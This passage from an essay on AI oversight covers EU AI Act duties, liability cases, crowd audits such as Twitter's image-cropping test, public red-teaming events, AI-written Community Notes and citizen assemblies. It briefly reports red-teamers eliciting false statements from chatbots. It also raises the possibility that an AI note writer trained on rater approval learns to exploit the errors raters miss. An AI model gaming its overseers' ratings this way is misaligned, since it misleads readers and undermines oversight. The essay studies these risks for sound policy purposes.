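The EU's AI Act places oversight duties on companies and other organisations, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. These requirements include all four of Passi and Singh's components in some form.

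Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest part of Article 14, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias. The article does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch, and it does not mention testing them with planted errors. It requires a second opinion only for remote biometric identifications, such as a face matched from camera footage, which at least two competent people must confirm separately before anyone acts on them. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

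The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the matching duties of deployers. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Together, the two articles imply that a person needs more than an assigned role to supervise well.

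They do little for private users. The Act's opening chapter, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer. It is fair that the florist therefore has no oversight duty when she cancels her home internet contract, but nobody else has a deployer's duty to train her or give her time either.

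If she instead used AI to filter job applications for her shop, she would be the deployer of a high-risk system. She would have to assign a competent overseer, who in a small shop would probably be her.

Neither article binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

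High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt from them unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The same amendment weakened the duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. Under the old *Article 4*, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. It also asked its AI Board, a body of national representatives, to recommend common objectives.

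The change may matter less for catching errors than it first appears. Pupils who read about ChatGPT's limits followed its wrong advice as often as those who had not, so general lessons are a poor substitute for practice. The old rule also barely addressed results. interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* notes that the Commission's guidance prescribed no curriculum, assessment or certificate. An employer could comply without finding out whether any of its staff could catch a mistake. Neither version of the rule requires a company to teach its private customers anything.

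### Who bears the blame when supervision fails

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, and so protects the system and its maker. Passi and Singh fear that users of AI agents will end up in this position. The florist would be in it if the internet company charged her €180 and the agent's maker pointed out that she had pressed "approve".

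Courts sometimes hold the maker responsible even when the user wasn't paying attention. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee, who was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, had bent down to look for a dropped phone when his car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

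Tesla argued that it should not be blamed for a distracted driver. But the jury decided that how Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. That finding is consistent with the road safety regulator's criticism of Autopilot's design. It also means that a court can hold a company responsible for foreseeable failures of supervision even when the supervisor was plainly careless.

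The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced on its *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page a brief against the verdict from a coalition of business groups. The groups objected to any duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

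Even if the verdict survives, it will not resolve the florist's case. It concerns a car under Florida law and awards money to bystanders. McGee settled with them separately, so the jury never had to decide whether a user who fails to supervise a machine can recover his own losses.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

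The directive makes it harder for makers to shift blame onto users with a warning. According to its preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so telling people to check an agent's work would not by itself protect the maker. The maker also can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third party was partly at fault. If a defective car killed a bystander in the EU, the maker could be liable to the family for the full loss even if the driver had been looking for a phone.

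But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The florist might have a claim under it if an agent deleted her family photographs, but not if it deleted her shop's order records. The directive also excludes her €180 fee, because that is a purely financial loss. For those losses, she would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

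Even when a user's harm is covered, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to it. A company could argue that the user was at fault for approving the agent's action. National courts will have to decide whether approving a step the user had no means of understanding counts as fault.

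## What can many users find together that one user cannot?

If enough people use a product, one of them can notice a fault that almost all the others miss. A court looks at one user's loss at a time, and the florist may never learn that she has suffered one. But the agent that missed her waiver clause probably cancels contracts for thousands of other people. One of them may be a lawyer who notices the clause, and another may call the internet company and hear about the waiver.

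### How numbers help, and where they don't

Suppose that each of n users notices and reports a fault with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Many users can find a fault together even if each of them is a poor overseer. If q, the chance that a given user notices and reports the fault, is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 63% with 1,000 users and over 99.99% with 10,000.

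Adding more users doesn't help if q is zero. For example, an agent might do its job correctly but also copy every customer's mailbox to an advertiser, and nobody would see anything wrong. q is close to zero for silent errors, because few people look for them.

Users may also all miss the same mistake. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Persian-speaking engineer noticed that Google Translate turned "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Suppose 10,000 people use a translation program, but only 50 of them read Persian. If each of those 50 independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting such a mistake, the chance that anyone reports it is about 5%.

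Some harms are visible only when many decisions are compared. Suppose a bank's software rejects 12% of applicants from one district and 10% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Each applicant sees only their own decision, which doesn't look unusual, and only the bank has the figures that would reveal the difference.

Someone at the company also has to read the reports. If the company reads one report in 100, the chance that it reads any of the few reports from 10,000 users is below 10%. It has some reason to read so few, because large groups also raise false alarms. If 0.1% of users wrongly complain about a harmless feature, 10,000 users will send about ten complaints, and somebody has to find out which complaints are right.

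### How Twitter's users tested its image cropping

Shen and colleagues define "everyday algorithm auditing" as people detecting and investigating a system's harmful behaviour while using it. They collected 15 cases. Users often found problems that developers had missed because they did not know where to look. One company spent months removing racial and gender bias from its image captioning software, then learned from users that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

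The best-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to the part its software predicted people would look at first, and the preview showed only the lighter-skinned man. When the user swapped the two halves of the picture, the preview still left out his colleague.

Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, so the tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Thousands of people joined in, varying the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and trying cartoon characters and dogs. Many had some technical skill, but few knew much about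 algorithms. Still, they were running controlled experiments, changing one thing at a time to rule out other explanations.

Twitter had tested the software itself. In its first response, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, Twitter said its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias, but conceded that it should have anticipated the potential for harm. A larger test, published in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), used randomly paired photographs and found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people. The difference was 7% among women and 2% among men.

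The users were therefore right about race, but not about everything. Some had reported that the software preferred men, but the test found an 8% difference in favour of women. Others had seen it crop pictures to women's chests. In Twitter's sample, it cropped about three pictures in 100 to somewhere other than the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt, at similar rates for men and women.

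If a 4% difference means that the software chose the white person 54 times in 100, a tester would need about 1,200 random pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. One striking pair of politicians could not establish it. Users were right to suspect bias, but measuring it took a large set of pictures chosen without regard to the result. Twitter, the company under suspicion, did the measuring itself, though it published its code so that others could repeat the work.

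Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. It began showing standard photographs in full and added an accurate preview.

### Structured audits and public red-teaming

Spontaneous audits depend on what happens to catch people's attention. A user had already noticed in January 2019 that Twitter cropped the heads off two women but not two men in the same picture, but few people joined in and nothing changed. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) adds that the people in such an audit may have no explicit or consistent goal, so nobody makes sure the tests cover the important cases.

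In 2022, Lam and colleagues built IndieLabel, a tool that helps laypeople check software that detects abusive comments. A user rates a small number of comments, and the tool predicts how she would rate thousands more and shows her where the software's ratings probably differ from hers. In a trial, 17 people without technical training found problems that experts had already documented and some that experts had largely overlooked. For example, the software was too lenient on veiled hatred and too strict on slurs that minorities had reclaimed. The trial was small, and the tool relied on predictions of people's opinions, but it let one person examine a pattern that she could not have seen by reading comments one at a time.

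*Why am I seeing this* (2024) describes a tool for testing personalised content. A language model invents several people who differ in an attribute the user wants to investigate, and gives each one a weekly schedule and browsing history. The user then compares what a website recommends to each of them. This is easier than recruiting volunteers, but an invented browsing history may differ from a real one in ways that affect the result.

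In public red-teaming, organisers invite outsiders to try to make an AI system misbehave. The largest early event was at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models in two and a half days. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. Attempts to elicit faulty mathematics succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information.

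The contestants were trying to cause errors, so these results don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. The results are also weak evidence of whether ordinary users would notice errors, since each contestant knew what kind to look for.

Later events recruited more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise in autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant invent facts and a film guide reveal endings. The 30 highest scorers then tested office software in person.

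Singapore's media and technology agency, IMDA, had experts from nine Asian countries test four models for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports more than 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages. More than 300 people continued the work online. Using local knowledge directly addresses shared blind spots, because a tester in California is unlikely to recognise an insult that depends on regional politics in Asia.

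Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom helped organise these events, argue that public red-teaming can spread to most countries that develop AI. They don't report how many flaws the public found that a company's own testers had missed, or how many of the flaws companies fixed. So the case for public red-teaming depends more on the range of people it brings in than on a measured advantage.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

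Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, is the largest permanent system in which laypeople check information together. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. This method, called "bridging", is meant to stop the larger political camp from winning every vote.

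The core of the system predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is how generous the rater usually is. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice roughly matches left and right. If only people on one side like a note, the last term captures the effect of their shared viewpoint on the ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of the note's helpfulness that viewpoint cannot explain. It must reach 0.40, f_n must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass further checks.

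The system also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to reach the helpfulness threshold. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero. A note whose ratings average 0.8 above what the raters' habits and viewpoints predict needs nine real ratings to reach the threshold, while one that averages 0.5 needs 36. This protects readers from notes that a few friends have promoted, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had failed only the helpfulness threshold, and about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among those at least six months old, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

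About 9% of notes are ever shown, and these appear an average of 26 hours after the post. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that only 13.5% of the notes that raters find helpful are showing by the time a post has reached half its eventual audience. Writing the notes and rating them both cause delay. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict.

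Published notes are generally good. A study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate, and another study found that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once it carried a note. The crowd's main weakness is that it publishes few notes and publishes them late.

### What changed when AI began to write the notes

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes. People still rate every note, and the programs choose posts partly based on users' requests for notes and questions such as whether a post is true. Users still spot many of the posts that need correcting, but they no longer have to research and write the corrections.

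In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, though the gap was smallest on the right. But X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI writer received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

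*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the American think tank R Street, seems to contradict this. It found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But R Street counted notes on all posts, and people write many notes on obscure posts that never attract enough raters. Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts, which is fairer to the human writers.

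AI soon came to write about half of the notes shown on X. Its share was 13.9% over the seven months R Street studied. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes shown in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that runs X's own AI program, the Community Writer, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it alone wrote 52% in June. By September X was showing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier.

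Miller and colleagues argue that AI adds to human work more than it replaces it. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note by a person and 30% had none by an AI. They take the first figure to mean that people saw the AI note and were content with it. That may often be true, but some people may have given up trying to write a note before an AI that is first on 60% of the posts where it competes with other writers.

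Indicator worries that a system meant to include a wider range of voices now depends on a few bots. X replies that people clearly value the notes and that human raters still have the final say. This is a serious reply, but it leaves all of the oversight to the raters.

X trains the Community Writer on what raters have found helpful before. Another program tracks ratings as they come in and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Earlier research on training with human approval suggests that a writer trained this way may also learn which errors raters overlook. No study has yet shown that this happens on X, but accuracy checks from before September 2025 can't rule it out. Outside experts should therefore check a sample of AI-written notes regularly. If one program writes half the notes, it may also repeat the same mistakes across thousands of posts, whereas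 human writers would make different ones.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which volunteers work more closely with AI. X's chatbot Grok drafts a note, and volunteers improve it by rating it and suggesting changes (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

### Manipulation, unpaid work and missing voices

Organised groups can try to capture any system that counts votes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down notes that they knew to be helpful, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. A minority of 5% to 20% could also suppress helpful notes on one political side.

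X has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final verdict. In the simulations it worked while bad raters were rare, but above roughly 12% they shifted the verdict, so the filter no longer caught them. The bad raters hardly increased the share of unhelpful notes that got through, so blocking a correction is much easier than getting a false one published.

These simulations may be too pessimistic. In some of them, most published notes were unhelpful even when every rater was honest, which fits poorly with the high accuracy of the real notes on vaccines. Still, 12% of raters is not many people in a small country or language. In a 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised Meta to initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks. The Board also warned that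 an algorithm that measures disagreement on a single scale may misrepresent a society divided by language, religion and caste at once, and may publish notes that majority groups agree on at a minority's expense.

All this checking is also work that benefits companies. In a comment to the Oversight Board, Renée DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis called writing and rating notes unpaid "data labor". Volunteers can reply that they choose to do it, and many contribute because they want false claims corrected. But many also stop contributing. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

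One way to support volunteers is to waste less of their time. R Street calculates that raters supply 304 ratings for every AI-written note that X shows, and 908 for every human-written one. Another way is to pay people. In 2021 Twitter offered cash prizes to outsiders who found more biases in its cropping software, much as companies pay for reports of security holes. Prizes work better for finding flaws than for rating notes, where they would attract people who rate quickly and carelessly.

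Participation also varies by language. Several comments to the Oversight Board presented evidence that X is far less likely to publish notes in languages other than English. Japanese is an exception. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* reports that the number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025 while the total number of writers fell, and that their notes do better than average. Notes in other languages can therefore succeed, but only if there are enough active raters. AI can write notes in a neglected language, but people still have to rate them.

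### What users need before their reports matter

Two cases studied by Shen and colleagues show why users need a shared place to compare what they find. Guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category discovered that the site still awarded it 2.5 out of 10. They couldn't talk to each other on the site, so each tested the rating system alone and left a warning in a hotel review. The fault was real, but it got little publicity. Business owners on Yelp used the site's forum to compare evidence for their claim that Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Their claim got wide attention and they brought many lawsuits, but they never proved it.

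The owners could see which reviews disappeared but not why, whereas anyone on Twitter could upload a test picture and see the result at once. People who suspect a bank's or an employer's software usually have even less access than the owners did, since they cannot submit a hundred invented applications to test it.

Testers also need legal protection, because without it the users who test most thoroughly take the greatest risk. Users can donate records of what a platform shows them, but *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that they may break the platform's terms of service and risk a ban. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith.

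Finally, someone must be obliged to respond to what users find. Twitter investigated its cropping voluntarily, after heavy publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered its minimum score to 1, but its users couldn't force it to. Many chatbots have a button for reporting a bad reply, yet a company can treat the reports as training data and never respond. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept cases from anyone and let people see whether others have had the same problem, but their editors can't make a company fix anything.

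The law creates duties mainly for grave cases. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner in the worst cases. The provider may learn of the incident from a user's report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, provided for a channel for the public and developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Under both laws, the report goes to officials, who may investigate, and the user has no general right to a reply from the company.

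The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for illegal content, requiring online platforms to accept reports from anyone, confirm receipt, decide on each report, and tell the sender the outcome and how to contest it. No comparable rule covers an agent that overlooks waiver clauses. If 50 customers each reported an unnecessary fee, the agent's maker could file the complaints separately and answer none, and the florist would have no way of knowing about the other 49.

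## Can citizens without technical training make sound judgements about AI policy?

Lawmakers could make companies answer such complaints, as the EU already does for illegal content. If a party proposed this, the florist could vote for it while knowing no more about AI than when her agent missed the clause. She can judge some parts of the proposal well, but not others.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

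How often agents wrongly accept fees is a question of fact, which experts can answer by testing agents on sample contracts. Suppose they find that agents make this error for five in every 1,000 customers. Suppose also that a law could prevent all five errors by making every customer confirm the fee in a ten-minute phone call. The 1,000 customers would then spend about 167 hours on the phone to save five of them €900 in total.

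No test can show whether that is worth it, or whether the agent's maker should pay for the errors instead. These are questions of value, and knowing how a language model works doesn't help anyone answer them. Laypeople should also have a say in which risks are acceptable, whatever their skill, because they would lose the money or spend the time.

In practice it is hard to keep facts and values apart. A voter who believes that AI agents almost never make mistakes will accept too much risk, however clear her values are. Experts also make value judgements, for example when they decide which errors are serious enough to count. Citizens therefore need to get facts from experts and be able to question those experts.

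### What surveys can and can't show

Concern about AI is widespread. Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, surveyed 1,454 people and found that more than 70% were concerned about each major risk listed, including misinformation (81%) and violations of privacy (79%). EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, in which 70% wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly and only 10% trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly. But 27% didn't know who should have the main responsibility for governing AI. Only about a tenth of the people invited to take the Swiss survey took it, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

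Citizens' knowledge of AI is patchier. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) tested a representative sample of 319 Americans before they discussed AI glasses. Only 38% could define a "hallucination", a false statement that a language model makes up, and 12% knew what kind of data such models use.

Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how the public might judge different proposals. Respondents can say they want strict rules without considering the downsides, and some make up an opinion on the spot.

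The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to get more considered answers by presenting people with arguments for and against each proposal. Its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 79% favoured a compulsory government test for AI that makes important decisions about people's lives. Its 2025 survey of 1,202 adults also found that majorities of 59% to 69% considered the arguments against such rules convincing. A yes-or-no poll would not have shown that people saw merit on both sides.

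### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot who study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. It gives them more time and information than a survey can. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a lottery among those who accept (*From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026).

In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, and the University of Geneva wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of the 734 who answered the survey, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by lottery. Volunteers tend to be better educated than other people, so the organisers weighted the lottery to correct for this. Graduates made up 44% of those who answered the survey, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final group. Weighting can't correct for every way volunteers differ from other people, such as being more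 interested in politics.

The assembly met over two weekends in November. On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI from a scientist and talked to two members of parliament. On the second day, they questioned more experts and listed the issues that mattered to them. They cut the list to five on the third day, then spent the last day drafting proposals and voting on them, with the text on a large screen so everyone could follow the changes.

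Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. People can propose these measures without knowing how to build a model, though a government would need economists to estimate the levy's effects.

A deliberative poll is a variant of this method in which researchers ask participants the same questions before and after they read briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Participants don't write proposals.

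### What citizens recommended, and to whom

In 2024 Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws. According to Missions Publiques (2024), the consultancy that helped run the panel, 1,170 of the 16,200 people invited volunteered. The organisers drew 60 of them, deliberately including extra young people, and paid each €320 for three weekends. Participants tried out AI applications, questioned experts and agreed almost unanimously on nine messages.

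The organisers did not explain how the technology works because they considered the citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological". The panel similarly wanted independent experts to advise governments, but elected politicians to make the final decisions. It also wanted the AI Act to treat deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, as high-risk instead of low-risk.

These messages were meant to set a general direction, not to propose specific measures, according to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2024, the prime minister thanked the citizens and told them it was now up to politicians to continue the work, according to *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, from Belgium's Permanent Representation to the EU.

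Citizens can give more specific advice when the topic is narrower. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that 24 Irish citizens met as a jury from September to December 2024 to discuss AI in health care. They made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation to ensure the health service uses AI ethically.

vTaiwan, a civic forum in Taiwan, used online voting to find disagreements before a discussion of AI governance. People voted on short statements, and software grouped the voters by their answers. Participants then discussed the five statements that had divided people most. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that their views moved closer together on some statements but stayed far apart on at least one. Discussion can therefore reveal a lasting difference in values as well as clear up a misunderstanding.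 Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also lists a deliberative poll held in Taiwan on using AI to make online information more reliable.

AI companies have also asked the public for advice. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered about 1,000 people to draft a "constitution" of principles for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*. Laypeople are well placed to choose principles because the choice depends mostly on values. But if they choose a principle such as fairness, the company still decides what counts as fair when it trains a model.

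Meta has used deliberative polls. In its 2023 forum on generative AI, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. About 900 people in five other countries took part in the next forum, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

In November 2025, six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, supported a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it.

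Wanting the final say over one's own money is a reasonable value judgement, but whether an approval prompt provides that control is a question of fact. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, so a company could give the public the prompt it asked for and still leave people poorly protected. Citizens give more useful advice when they say what they want to be protected from and leave the choice of safeguard to people who can test it.

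### How participants' knowledge and opinions changed

The Stanford lab measured what the 319 Americans learned at Meta's forum on AI glasses in November 2025.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What is frontier AI? | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What are AI wearables? | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What is a hallucination? | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How do AI models learn? | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What kind of data do language models use? | 12.0% | 13.4% |

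Participants learned what the terms meant but little about how AI works. This gap matters less for deciding whether glasses should record strangers than for estimating how often the glasses would record them by mistake.

Their opinions changed as well. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, while support fell only from 18.2% to 16.0%. Most of the shift came from a fall in the number of undecided or neutral people. Support for no rules on using the glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%.

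A control group answered the same questions without taking part in the forum, but the lab's report compares only the answers the two groups gave beforehand. Some of the change may therefore have come from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

Participants in these events usually become more favourable to AI. In Belgium their average trust in it rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of five, though there was apparently no control group. The Swiss assembly also reported a more positive view afterwards. The share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points in all ten national groups at Meta's forums.

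The American gains of 4.6 points in 2023 and 9.0 in 2025 were smaller than the 11.6-point drop in opinion outside the forums between those years. Before any discussion, 49.8% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% of a different group in 2025.

### Who frames the question and chooses the experts

Critics suspect that participants become more favourable to AI because of what organisers choose to tell them. Petit and Oleart attended all three weekends of the Belgian panel and argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that it gave a democratic appearance to policies that large technology companies had already influenced.

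The panel's questions were about how Europe should respond to AI, on the assumption that AI would continue to develop. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. When participants were critical of AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the participants' views.

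The most damaging of these criticisms concerns the change of speakers. Average agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5 out of five during the panel. Whether AI threatens jobs is largely a question of fact that laypeople can't settle among themselves, so they depend on whoever the organisers invite.

But the framing did not determine everything the panel said. Press Club Brussels reports that the panel's concerns about deepfakes and the environment went beyond what EU policy covered. Although Meta organised the glasses forum with Stanford, participants came to oppose a product feature and the absence of rules.

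Organisers can't avoid influencing participants by telling them less. The Belgian organisers gave no initial briefing so that citizens could decide which themes to discuss. But they handed out a reading list that included a book by Microsoft's president, and the citizens' early impressions came largely from demonstrations of AI products.

A better safeguard is to let outsiders with opposing interests check the materials and nominate speakers. Academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the balance and accuracy of the briefing materials for the forum on agents.

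The Swiss assembly shows why outside checks matter even when participants are satisfied. Participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but an EPFL professor gave the opening lecture, and one of the final proposals was for long-term funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. Participants may well have wanted this anyway, since respondents to the Swiss survey trusted universities more than other institutions, but an independent organiser would have removed the doubt about EPFL's influence.

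### Advice, authority and speed

Most mini-publics can only advise. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) explains that the company uses its forums to complement input from experts and others, so Meta still makes the decision.

Governments can also leave citizens out of the negotiations over policy. In October 2025, Stanford held a deliberative poll on Colorado's law on AI that makes important decisions about people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. That same month, Colorado's governor set up a group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts to rework the law. The group met in private and agreed on a plan in March 2026, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act*.

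Giving mini-publics more power would raise a different problem, because nobody elected their members. Petit and Oleart cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that everyone else would have to defer blindly to the few who took part, and that empowering a few people rarely empowers the many.

The small number of members strengthens her case. If 24 of 40 members back a proposal, support in the whole population could plausibly range from about 45% to 75%, even with random selection. The members have also heard evidence that other citizens have not.

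Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the aim was not to replace legislators. This answers Lafont, but only because politicians may ignore the advice.

In Ireland, mini-publics studied same-sex marriage and abortion in detail, and their recommendations took effect only because a majority of voters then approved them in referendums. No country has yet used this process for AI, and it would suit a few basic questions better than a long technical law.

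Citizen panels can work within months, but their advice can still come too late. The Belgian panel presented its conclusions three months after its first meeting, and the Swiss assembly published its report three months after it met. The Belgian panel first met in February 2024, though, two months after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, so its advice on deepfakes could not influence that agreement.

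Deciding to hold a citizens' assembly can take longer than running one. In December 2025, an Irish parliamentary committee called for an assembly on AI, RTÉ reported. Six months later it was still asking for one, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

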